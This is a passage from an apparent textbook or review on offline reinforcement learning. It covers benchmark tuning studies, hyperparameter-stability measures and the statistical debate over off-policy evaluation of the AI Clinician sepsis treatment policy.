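Fu and colleagues chose simulators because testing candidates on a real system is expensive and hard for other groups to repeat, and scoring them with off-policy evaluation (OPE) can be unreliable. As a warning about OPE, they cite a 2017 contest on placing online advertisements. The dataset was exceptionally large, but the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. In a simulator, researchers can run a policy enough times to measure its true performance as precisely as they need.

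Researchers can also change one thing at a time in a simulator. They can test two policies from the same starting conditions, or vary only the size of the dataset or the noise in the records. A hospital that compares two policies on different groups of patients may not know whether a difference in results comes from the policies or the patients.

The main criticisms of D4RL depend on these advantages. Qin and colleagues needed the simulator's true scores to show that OPE picked poor policies. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards, then ran them to see how they behaved, which nobody could do with patients. Benchmarks also help find failures. If a method does badly on a simulated pipeline, even with a known reward and with its settings chosen in the simulator, an engineer has good reason to doubt it on a real one.

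A success supports a weaker conclusion, because it depends on conditions that the real system may not share. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that D4RL does not explore randomness in the environment in depth, and named health care as a field where such randomness matters. They hoped researchers would move on to real medical records, and wrote that reliable evaluation there would require either tests in the real system or OPE.

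## How much results depend on tuning: a study of 160,000 training runs

In many of the benchmark results above, researchers chose hyperparameters by running trained policies in the simulator. A results table usually shows only the winning setting, so readers can't see how the others did. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports every score from about 200 settings for most pairings of algorithm and dataset. The study trained 162,864 policies, using nearly a million hours of graphics processor time.

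### The training runs and the score

The study covers 114 datasets in the Minari format. Half are robot and maze tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. The other half are Atari video games, where the policy chooses one of a few buttons to press.

Omi and colleagues tested ten algorithms, including behaviour cloning, BCQ, CQL and IQL. Another was BCP, which is behaviour cloning on only the better-scoring records. They also tested ReBRAC, which refines TD3BC by penalising the policy and the Q-function separately, and Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from the recent history and a requested total reward. The other three, ACT, VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy, are imitation methods from robotics that predict several actions at a time. Only behaviour cloning, BCP, BCQ, CQL and Decision Transformer were also tested on Atari.

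For each pairing, the search drew some settings at random and used earlier scores to propose others. The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could vary a thousandfold, and CQL's penalty weight could range from 0.1 to 10. The best tenth of the trials used settings near the edge of an allowed range about as often as the rest did, so the limits probably did not exclude many good settings. Omi and colleagues scored each finished policy over 100 runs in the simulator.

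On their scale, random actions score 0 and the average return in the dataset scores 1. A score below 1 therefore means the learned policy does worse than the records. This can be hard to see on D4RL's scale, which is based on expert performance. Scores can be very high when the records are poor. Several algorithms scored 11.13 on one pole-balancing dataset.

To compare algorithms, Omi and colleagues averaged the best quarter of settings on each dataset, then combined the datasets in two ways. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 1:

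$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(1 - x_i,\, 0),$$

where $x_i$ is the score on dataset $i$. Four datasets with scores of 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 have an interquartile mean of 1.0 and a gap of 0.225. The gap is the more useful number where failures do harm, because it includes the 0.2 and does not let the 1.4 offset it. Both numbers describe an algorithm after successful tuning in a simulator.

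### How tuning reversed IQL and BCQ

Omi and colleagues also ran the original code for BCQ, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and Decision Transformer, with the settings their inventors recommended or had used on the most similar dataset. On the 49 datasets shared by the two sets of runs, BCQ did better than IQL on both measures with these settings, but IQL did better on both after tuning. An engineer who compared the two with published settings would have chosen the one that does worse when both are well tuned.

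The settings may not explain the whole reversal, because the tuned policies also came from different code. The order depends on the task. The table gives interquartile means after tuning.

| Collection | Datasets | Best algorithm | Behaviour cloning | BCQ | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 6 | ACT, 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Adroit hand | 12 | Decision Transformer, 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
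| Kitchen | 3 | ACT, 2.13 | 1.74 | 0.16 | 1.53 |
| PointMaze | 8 | BCQ, 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| MuJoCo robots | 28 | IQL, above 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.02 | above 1.03 |
| Atari | 52 | BCP, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | not run |

IQL and BCQ tie on the robot hand. IQL is far ahead in the kitchen, and BCQ is ahead in PointMaze, where a simple ball replaces the four-legged robot. On Atari, BCQ does little better than random play. CQL ranks last overall on the continuous tasks but third on Atari. Even the best algorithm in PointMaze does far worse than the hand-written controller that produced the records.

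### How the mix of tasks changes the ranking

ACT leads across all 57 continuous datasets. To see how much this depends on which datasets are included, Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes. An algorithm other than ACT came first on both measures in 24.7% of the subsets with ten datasets and 15.5% of those with 20. By searching through the subsets, they found one with 12 datasets that put ACT clearly first, one with ten that favoured Decision Transformer and another with 12 that favoured BCQ. The original Decision Transformer paper used 12 datasets for its continuous tasks, so benchmarks of this size are not unusual.

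The source of the records also matters. Omi and colleagues grouped the continuous datasets by what had produced them: people, trained agents, scripts, cloned policies, or a mixture of agents and planners. They ranked the algorithms within each group and compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of algorithms in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

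The average $\tau$ was about 0.17. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, and two groups ranked about 26 of those pairs in the same order, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Random groups of the same sizes agreed more often, with a $\tau$ of about 0.26. A ranking based on records from trained agents, which make up 32 of the 57 datasets, is therefore weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank on records made by people.

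### The settings that mattered most

The *random seed* fixes the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. Researchers usually repeat a run with several seeds to show that a result is reliable. Omi and colleagues found that scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 pairings of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were similar in size. Running more seeds therefore shows how repeatable one setting's results are, but it can't make up for a poor search over settings.

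To find the most influential settings, Omi and colleagues measured how consistently scores rose or fell as each setting increased. On Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. On the continuous tasks, the answer depended on the algorithm:

| Algorithm | Most influential setting |
|---|---|
| BCQ | Discount factor |
| CQL | Threshold for the conservative penalty |
| ReBRAC | Strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near recorded actions |
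| Decision Transformer | Size of the network |
| ACT and VQ-BeT | Learning rate |
| Diffusion Policy | Number of diffusion steps |

A few settings usually mattered much more than the rest. The top three of BCQ's 11 settings accounted for about 71% of the total association with its scores, compared with 27% if all 11 had mattered equally. For CQL and ReBRAC, the main setting controls how pessimistic the algorithm is. However, the top settings often changed from one dataset to another.

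This method can underestimate how much pessimism matters, because both too little and too much of it do harm. If the best value lies in the middle, scores rise and then fall as pessimism increases, so a measure of steady trends may show almost no effect.

Most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, which Omi and colleagues suggest as a practical budget. On the continuous tasks, the ranking of algorithms took longer to settle. Each trial is scored in the simulator, so even this reduced budget means running 25 to 50 policies.

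### Defaults taken from other tasks

For users who can't afford a search, Omi and colleagues recommend defaults taken from earlier ones. The procedure for each algorithm is simple:

1. Take the best tenth of the trials on each earlier task.
2. Pool these trials across tasks.
3. Use the median of each numerical setting, and the most common choice for settings such as network type.

The researchers tested six algorithms on 25 tasks that they had left out when computing the new default settings. The interquartile mean was 0.47 with the standard defaults of a popular software library, 0.70 with the new defaults, and 0.93 with full tuning on each task. The optimality gap fell from 0.55 with the library's defaults to 0.41 with the new ones and 0.27 with full tuning. On both measures, the new defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without any tests on the new task.

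The procedure works because good settings overlap between tasks. Depending on the algorithm, 61% to 83% of the new default values fell within the range that had worked well on a held-out task, compared with 33% to 63% of the library's values. But the procedure needs simulators that resemble the real system, as does the D4RL proposal to tune on one simulated robot and report results on another.

### Measuring hyperparameter stability

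*Hyperparameter stability* means how little a method's real performance changes across the settings a user might plausibly choose. To measure it, list $N$ settings before seeing any results, train a policy with each and find its true average score. Sort the scores so that $v_1 \le v_2 \le \dots \le v_N$. Three numbers are then useful:

- The **mean** is the expected score of a setting picked at random.
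- The **worst score**, $v_1$, is the result of the unluckiest choice.
- The **expected best score after $k$ real tests** is what a user can expect after trying $k$ different settings, picked at random, and keeping the best.

The last of these is

$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where the fraction is the probability that setting $i$ is the best of the $k$ tested.

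Suppose method A scores 90, 40, 35, 30 and 20 over five settings, and method B scores 75, 72, 70, 68 and 65. If we test only two of A's settings, there are ten possible pairs. The higher score is 90 in four pairs, 40 in three, 35 in two and 30 in one, so the average higher score is 58.

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score | 20 | 65 |
| Mean, or one test | 43 | 70 |
| Expected best of two | 58 | 72.4 |
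| Expected best of three | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Expected best of four | 80 | 74.4 |
| Best of all five | 90 | 75 |

A is the better choice only for a user who can test at least four settings, but a conventional results table would rank A first, with 90 against 75 for B. If each test means treating a group of patients, the groups treated during testing also get worse policies with A, averaging 43 against 70 with B, however many settings the hospital tries.

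A reported result has to include the range of settings, because narrowing that range can raise the scores without any change to the algorithm. If A's inventors listed only its two best settings, its mean would rise to 65 and its worst score to 40.

A method can be stable across seeds but still sensitive to its settings. Method A's best setting might score 89, 90 and 91 with three seeds, while a small change to that setting lowers the score to 40. A method that scores 30 at every setting is perfectly stable but performs poorly, so the measures include actual scores as well as the spread between them.

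### Counting the real tests

The idea of reporting the expected best score at each budget came from research on language processing. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, brought it to offline RL. They define the *online evaluation budget* as the number of trained policies that a user can try in the real system. Their formula allows the same setting to come up more than once:

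$$E_k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right].$$

Repeated settings waste some of the tests, so method A would need six draws instead of four to overtake B.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the formula to the published NeoRL scores for the hopping robot. With one test, behaviour cloning had an expected return of 1,794 and CQL 1,773. With three tests, the figures were 2,179 and 2,072. The NeoRL researchers had tried only three settings for cloning, so its figures stop at three tests. CQL reached 2,161 with four tests, 2,391 with eight and 2,832 with all 30. A user with four tests or fewer would have done better with cloning, although an ordinary results table would show CQL far ahead.

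This comparison is uneven because the number of settings differed. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore gave cloning, CQL and TD3BC equal search budgets on simulated stock trading, building energy and industrial control. Cloning was again competitive when few tests were available. They warn that their measure has limited use where risk matters, because it reflects only the best policy found. A hospital would also want to know how badly the other policies did during the tests.

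Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, define a method more strictly, as an algorithm plus a range for each hyperparameter that stays the same on all datasets. By this definition, a paper that uses different ranges for each task is proposing a different method for each one. They also observe that many papers tune hyperparameters by testing in the target system without stating how many tests they ran. One example is *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), on bus scheduling. Its main results use settings picked by trial in the simulated "real environment", and a later section tries to choose them from logs.

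Jackson and colleagues also dropped the assumption that one test reveals a policy's true average. They trained 20 policies per method with randomly drawn settings, then simulated a user who has eight of those policies and a limited number of test runs, each giving a single return. The user chooses which policy to run next by a standard rule (an upper-confidence-bound bandit) that favours policies with high or uncertain estimates. After the last run, the user keeps the policy with the best estimate, and that policy's true average is the method's score.

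Running more tests sometimes made the result worse. On D4RL's medium hopper data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average than the good ones but a higher best run. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*. Suppose one policy always scores 70, while each distractor scores 100 half the time and 20 the rest, for an average of 60. If each policy is run once, a single distractor has a 50% chance of looking better, and with three distractors there is an 87.5% chance that at least one does. In the same way, a dosing policy tested on only a few patients could be chosen over one that is better on average.

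No algorithm did well on all nine of the study's datasets. ReBRAC was best on five datasets for at least one test budget (the number of tests allowed during tuning), and IQL was best on four. TD3-AWR, which the study introduced as a combination of the two, beat ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets, even though it had a wider range of settings to search. This result is better evidence of progress than a high best score because it takes into account how many tests it takes to find a good setting.

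### Methods that claim to need little tuning

Several recent methods are designed to remove this problem. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, modified TD3BC so that it sets its own balance between high estimated value and closeness to the recorded actions. After each trial update, their method (ASPC) checks how much the estimated values and the distance from the recorded actions have changed, then adjusts the balance to prevent sudden jumps.

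Tan and colleagues ran ASPC with one configuration on 39 D4RL datasets and compared it with methods that included IQL and ReBRAC with settings chosen for each dataset. The table shows average scores on D4RL's scale.

| Tasks | ASPC, one configuration | ReBRAC, tuned per dataset | IQL, tuned per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running robots | 82.1 | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| Maze2D | 147.2 | 96.7 | 46.2 |
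| AntMaze | 74.5 | 76.8 | 58.3 |

ASPC did about as well as ReBRAC on the robot tasks, much better in Maze2D and slightly worse in AntMaze. This is a strong result for a method that isn't tuned for each dataset. It shows that one configuration works across many simulated tasks, but it doesn't give the mean or worst score over a range of configurations.

*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) removes the weight on pessimism altogether. Its method first learns to imitate the recorded actions, then searches for high-value actions among those the imitator could produce. Using the same hyperparameters on 40 simulated tasks from OGBench, a newer suite, it outperformed rivals with hand-tuned settings on the overall distribution of scores. Limiting the search in this way is still a choice about how cautious to be. On the heparin ward, clinicians sometimes gave dose B, so the method would allow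 it and, because of B's lucky average, prefer it.

Automatic adjustment can't settle that case either, because it works from the same few records of dose B. It can still save computing time and avoid settings that make training unstable.

Some methods adjust their caution automatically but still have settings that control the adjustment. *Conservative Query and Adaptive Regularization for Offline RL Under Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) increases caution for less familiar actions, but the user still sets the maximum and how steeply caution rises. The version of CQL that Omi and colleagues tuned adjusts its penalty weight to meet a threshold, and that threshold was its most influential setting.

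Changing a method's settings and reporting the scores gives direct evidence of its stability. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for HiP3, a method that continues to learn after deployment. With three values of one setting, the mean score over four robot tasks was 80.0, 82.1 and 81.2. With three values of another, it was 79.8, 82.1 and 79.9. By the measures above, the first sweep has a mean of 81.1 and a worst score of 80.0, which is very stable. However, the sweeps are narrow and change only one setting at a time, so they can't reveal bad combinations. The default scored highest in both sweeps, possibly because HiP3's developers chose it using scores like these.

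*Moment Matching Q-Learning* (2026) also claims that its method is highly robust and needs no complex search, based on varying settings such as the weight on the Q-learning term in D4RL tasks. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) tuned two settings for each environment to get its main offline results, but more modestly reports that one pair shared across environments performed about as well.

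Other new methods still need substantial tuning. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets two weights for each task, one between 0.05 and 10 and the other between 0.0003 and 10. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds six hyperparameters but keeps the search small to avoid fitting the benchmark too closely. The tests of both stable and unstable methods all used simulated tasks, so none shows how a setting would perform on hospital records.

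### What a general ranking can tell a user

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, argue that no general ranking can determine what a particular deployment needs. They study agents that start with prior knowledge from offline sources, such as a trained policy or a set of old records, and keep learning in use. This knowledge is valid only under some conditions, and nobody can know the limits in advance. Every method relies on it to some degree, so a benchmark ranking shows which degree of reliance suited the benchmark, and the order can change when the conditions do. They argue that adding tasks mostly adds conflicting results, which an average then hides.

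The researchers tested three choices in simulation: whether to start from the offline policy, whether to keep a conservative penalty and whether to keep the old data. Each choice helped on one task and hurt on another. They propose comparing the prior knowledge with the task before deployment, for example by checking coverage, and then monitoring whether it still helps as new data arrive.

They consider the objection that the field only needs better benchmarks, and reply that benchmarks and monitoring are complementary because benchmarks can still narrow the list of candidates. The JumpStart results show that a general ranking of algorithms helps with this, and that knowing something about the data helps further. Three algorithms picked at random from ten would include the best one for a dataset 30% of the time, while the three with the best average on other tasks included it 47% of the time.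 Omi and colleagues also trained a model to pick three algorithms based on features of the dataset, such as who produced the records and how long each run lasted, and its picks included the best one 63% of the time.

Good defaults help in the same limited way. A hospital that can't test settings should use defaults that worked on many earlier tasks rather than a library's arbitrary ones. The monitoring that Ma and colleagues propose would come too late for the first patients because it needs data from the policy in use. Defaults alone may still leave a policy well below current practice. With the new defaults, the average shortfall from the records was 0.41. In the earlier heparin example, where random dosing kept 20% of patients in range and the clinicians kept 65%, a policy with that shortfall would keep only about 47% in range.

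## Judging a policy without using it: the AI Clinician for sepsis

A hospital with a newly trained policy and no simulator has to use old records to estimate how patients would do under that policy. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive care doctors support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors vary widely in how much of each they give and when.

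Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), trained a policy to set both doses. Without treating anyone with it, they reported that the policy's estimated value was reliably higher than the doctors'. The same evaluation also tended to rate giving no drugs at all above the doctors' care, and much of the later debate is about why this happened.

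### Building the AI Clinician

The training records came from 17,083 stays in five intensive care units at a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient, the researchers took 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, and summarised them every four hours for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They then built the decision process in five steps:

1. **States.** A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state.
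2. **Actions.** Fluid and vasopressor doses each had five levels, made up of zero and four ranges of equal frequency. Together they give 25 combinations.
3. **Reward.** A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 at the end of the record, and one who had died earned −100. All earlier rewards were 0, and $\gamma$ was 0.99.
4. **Transitions.** The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each next state. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could only choose treatments that doctors used fairly often.
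5. **Policy.** An algorithm called policy iteration computed the value of a policy, switched to the best action in each state, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The result is a table with one recommended pair of doses for each state. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 such tables from different clusterings, estimated the value of each on Boston patients left out of its training, and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Choosing the best of 500 estimates favours those that are high by chance, as with dose B on the heparin ward. They therefore tested the chosen policy on separate records of 79,073 stays across the United States, using death in hospital as the outcome.

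On these records, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for converting such values into death rates. For mortality $m$ and records of average length $T$, the value is roughly $100\,\gamma^T(1-2m)$. Ignoring the discount, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of about 8%. With the discount applied over 14 steps, the average length in the Boston data, it corresponds to less than 2%. The actual hospital mortality was 16.4%. Komorowski and colleagues noted that attempts at new sepsis treatments had failed for ten to fifteen years. Halving mortality by changing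 two doses would therefore be extraordinary, and a value this high is a reason to look closely at the estimator.

### Reweighting old histories

Komorowski and colleagues used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to old histories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Let a history $h$ be one patient's full sequence of states and actions, with discounted return $G(h)$. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

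$$p_\pi(h) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $P$ describes how patients respond to treatment. Nobody knows $P$, but it is the same whichever policy chooses the doses. If we divide the history's probability under the learned policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, $P$ cancels and leaves the weight

$$w(h) = \frac{p_\pi(h)}{p_{\pi_b}(h)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}.$$

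The value of the learned policy is then an average over histories that the doctors produced:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_h p_\pi(h)\,G(h) = \sum_h p_{\pi_b}(h)\,w(h)\,G(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\,w\,G\,].$$

With $n$ recorded patients, the ordinary importance sampling estimate is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i$. It is right on average if the doctors sometimes take each action that the policy would take, and if the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes.

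Suppose a policy always recommends one action per state, and the doctors choose that action with probability 0.5 at each of ten steps. A history that matches the policy at every step has a weight of $(1/0.5)^{10} = 1{,}024$. Any other history has a weight of 0, because the policy would never have produced it. The chance of a full match is 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of 10,000 patients have matching histories, and the rest have no influence on the estimate.

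### Counting the patients who matter

The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a single number. If every return has variance $\sigma^2$ and we treat the weights as fixed, the weighted average $\sum w_i G_i / \sum w_i$ has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An ordinary average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ patients has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

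In the example, ten equal weights of 1,024 give an effective sample size of exactly 10. When weights are unequal, the effective sample size is smaller than the number of patients with nonzero weight. One patient with a weight of 1,000 and ten with a weight of 10 give about 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one person's outcome.

Evaluating a policy with one fixed choice per state discards most histories, so Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a version of the AI Clinician that takes its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. This gives every history some weight. But in the ten-step example, if the doctors' other choices are spread evenly, it raises the expected effective sample size only from about 10 to about 12, because a single disagreement still cuts a history's weight by a factor of 99.

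Evaluating a policy that takes the recommended action only 75% of the time would raise the number to about 1,070. Gottesman and colleagues recommend policies that allow more than one action partly for this reason and partly because a doctor would probably choose among several suggestions. The estimate then applies only to the looser policy.

### Less variance, more bias

Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients, so the estimate jumps with the number of histories that happen to match. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead:

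$$\hat J_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The table shows three possible outcomes of the ten-step example, with a return of 1 for survival and 0 for death.

| Matching histories | Survivors among them | Ordinary estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 61% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 82% | 80% |
| 13 | 11 | 113% | 85% |

If the true survival rate is 80%, the typical error is about 29 percentage points for the ordinary estimate and 13 for the weighted one. The weighted estimate also can't fall outside the range of recorded outcomes. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, ordinary estimates fell outside the possible range of −100 to 100 by many orders of magnitude.

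Dividing by the sum of the weights biases the estimate. With a single patient, the weight cancels, and the estimate is that patient's outcome under the doctors' care, regardless of which policy is being evaluated. The bias disappears as the data grow, but that can take far more data than any hospital has.

Suppose 5,000 patients are mildly ill and 5,000 are severely ill. At each of ten steps, doctors agree with the policy 90% of the time for mild patients and 30% of the time for severe ones. Under the policy, 95% of the mild patients and 60% of the severe ones would survive, so its true survival rate is 77.5%. Doctors agree with the policy at all ten steps for about 1,740 mild patients. The expected number of such severe patients is 0.03, so 97% of datasets like this have no severe patient whose treatment matches the policy throughout. In those datasets, the weighted estimate is about 95%.

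The usual output doesn't reveal this problem. The effective sample size is about 1,740, which looks large enough. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded patients, would give a 95% interval of roughly 94% to 96%, because resampling can't add severe matches that the data don't contain. Komorowski and colleagues also used bootstrapping and acknowledged that its intervals might be biased. The average weight is a useful extra check. It should be close to 1, but here it is about 0.5 because half of the patients are missing from the estimate.

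The weights also need the doctors' probabilities, which nobody recorded, so an analyst has to estimate them from the same records. Small errors in these estimates multiply with each step. If doctors choose an action half the time and the estimate is 45%, the weight after ten such steps is almost three times too large. The error cancels in the weighted version if it is equal for every patient, but if it affects only some kinds of patient, they get too much influence.

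Komorowski and colleagues tested part of this problem. They kept the AI Clinician fixed and estimated the doctors' policy in 500 ways, using different clusterings. The lower confidence bound for the AI Clinician was above the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of these comparisons. It was not in the other third, so whether the AI Clinician had a clear advantage depended on how they modelled the doctors.

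### Why giving no drugs scored well

Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, published their analysis a few months before that system appeared. They trained their own sepsis policy, with 750 states and 25 actions, on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database, and repeatedly held out a fifth of the patients for testing.

Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a treatment history that matched the policy at every step. The true effective sample size can't be larger than this count and may be smaller. These patients' records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for the whole group, because a shorter record has fewer steps where treatment could differ from the policy. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

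They then compared their policy with the doctors, random dosing and no treatment. One weighted estimator ranked no treatment highest. Its estimate for that policy uses only patients who never received either drug, and most of them were less ill from the start. The weights should correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients more heavily, but there are almost no such patients.

Another estimator, which adds a fitted model of the rewards to reduce variance, favoured the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's overestimates. On its own, the model valued the policy at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care within a day. When they removed the model, the policy's apparent advantage disappeared.

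The recommendations were unstable. In a simpler version with 100 states, Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering from different random starting points, and the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, they agreed on 14%. When policies recommended different treatments for the same patient, the value estimates were too imprecise to show which, if either, was best.

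Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made the same argument about the AI Clinician. They pointed out that in its published results, a policy of giving no treatment scored higher than the doctors for most of the 500 models. They also argued that the evaluation favors a policy that disagrees with the doctors about very sick patients. If such a patient dies, the death counts fully against the doctors and hardly at all against the policy.

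Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, which used one-hour steps instead of four-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. It had a high estimated value, but in the patient chart they published, it recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They objected that the rebuilt system used a different model and a small, unrepresentative group of patients, and that one chart proves nothing about either system. Both objections are fair. The chart gives an example of a policy with a high estimated value and questionable advice, but it does not show what the AI Clinician would have recommended.

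On the no-treatment result, they agreed that the estimate is based only on the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician is different because it gives more vasopressors than the doctors do. They added that when a policy and the doctors disagree, the records contain little evidence about which was right, so the method isn't systematically biased towards either.

The argument about vasopressors shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-treatment policy, but it doesn't show which patients dominated the estimate. A policy can give more drugs on average and still match the doctors mainly on patients who need few. In the national data, doctors gave close to the recommended amount of fluid only about 36% of the time. Even if the policy and doctors had agreed on both doses 60% of the time, independently at each step, only about 62 of the 79,073 patients would have matched over 14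 steps. Real agreement is uneven, so more may have matched, but these were probably the patients whose treatment was simplest. The distribution of weights would show whether they dominated the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always examining this distribution, but neither the main text of the 2018 paper nor the reply reports it.

Komorowski and colleagues give two further pieces of evidence in their reply. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so the policy rarely recommends something unheard of. This is better support for single decisions than for sequences of decisions, because the data contain far fewer examples of each recommended sequence. They also simulated 2.5 million patients with their transition model and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. But the simulated patients received the doctors'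 usual treatments, for which records are plentiful, so the check can't show how accurate the model is for treatments where the AI Clinician differs from doctors.

The two sides were closer to agreement on whether to use the system. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and called for prospective tests. Gottesman and three of the AI Clinician's developers had also published joint guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care that January.

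### Lower mortality among patients whose doctors agreed

The 2018 paper had a second argument, which seems to avoid these statistical difficulties. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below them. The graph is a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point where the given and recommended doses match.

Doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who also die more often, so severity of illness confounds the relationship between treatment and death. Suppose a policy recommends no vasopressor for anyone, and the drug has no effect on survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill and 5% of them die, while 200 are severely ill and 40% die. Doctors withhold the drug from 90% of the mildly ill patients and 10% of the severely ill ones.

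| | Doctor agreed with the policy | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 720 patients, 36 deaths | 80 patients, 4 deaths |
| Severely ill | 20 patients, 8 deaths | 180 patients, 72 deaths |
| Mortality | 5.9% | 29.2% |

In this example, mortality is one-fifth as high among patients whose doctor agreed with the policy, even though following the policy doesn't change any patient's outcome. An analyst could remove this difference by comparing patients of equal severity. With real patients, doctors also respond to things that may not be in the record, such as how a patient looks, and no statistical test can show that the record is complete.

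Gottesman and colleagues drew the curves for their learned policy, for random dosing and for no treatment. All three were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. This is partly because most doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the four non-zero dose levels are close to zero on the scale of the graph. Unless a policy recommends the top level, the difference between its dose and the dose given is nearly equal to the dose given. The curve then mostly shows that patients on high doses die more often.

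In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded a separate flaw. They had averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more fluid than the policy recommended, and later a litre less, counted as having followed it exactly. They published new curves based on total absolute differences, which correct the averaging but not the confounding.

### Random policies as a test of the estimator

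Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that researchers should use such deliberately poor policies as routine controls. If random dosing or giving every patient the maximum dose scores higher than the doctors' treatment, the evaluation is probably at fault. The paper also recommends behaviour cloning as a baseline.

They largely reproduced the AI Clinician's data preparation and ran 17,550 evaluations, covering ten policies, nine performance measures, 13 patient groups and three reward designs. One reward depended only on survival. Another added points for changes in organ function and in lactate, a sign that tissues lack oxygen. The third used an early-warning score based on vital signs. The algorithms' apparent performance changed substantially with the measure and the reward, and random policies sometimes did better than the learned ones.

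The result means that a researcher who reports one estimator and one reward could have ranked the policies differently with another reasonable choice. "Doubly robust" estimates, which combine importance sampling with a fitted model, do not remove this difficulty because they also depend on the effective sample size, as *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains. The result does not show that random dosing would be good for patients, or that every learned policy is useless.

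### What doctors do with the advice

All these estimates are for a policy acting alone, but Komorowski and colleagues intended the policy to advise doctors. Festor and colleagues published a safety case study of the AI Clinician in 2022. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) built on the AI Clinician to study how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations.

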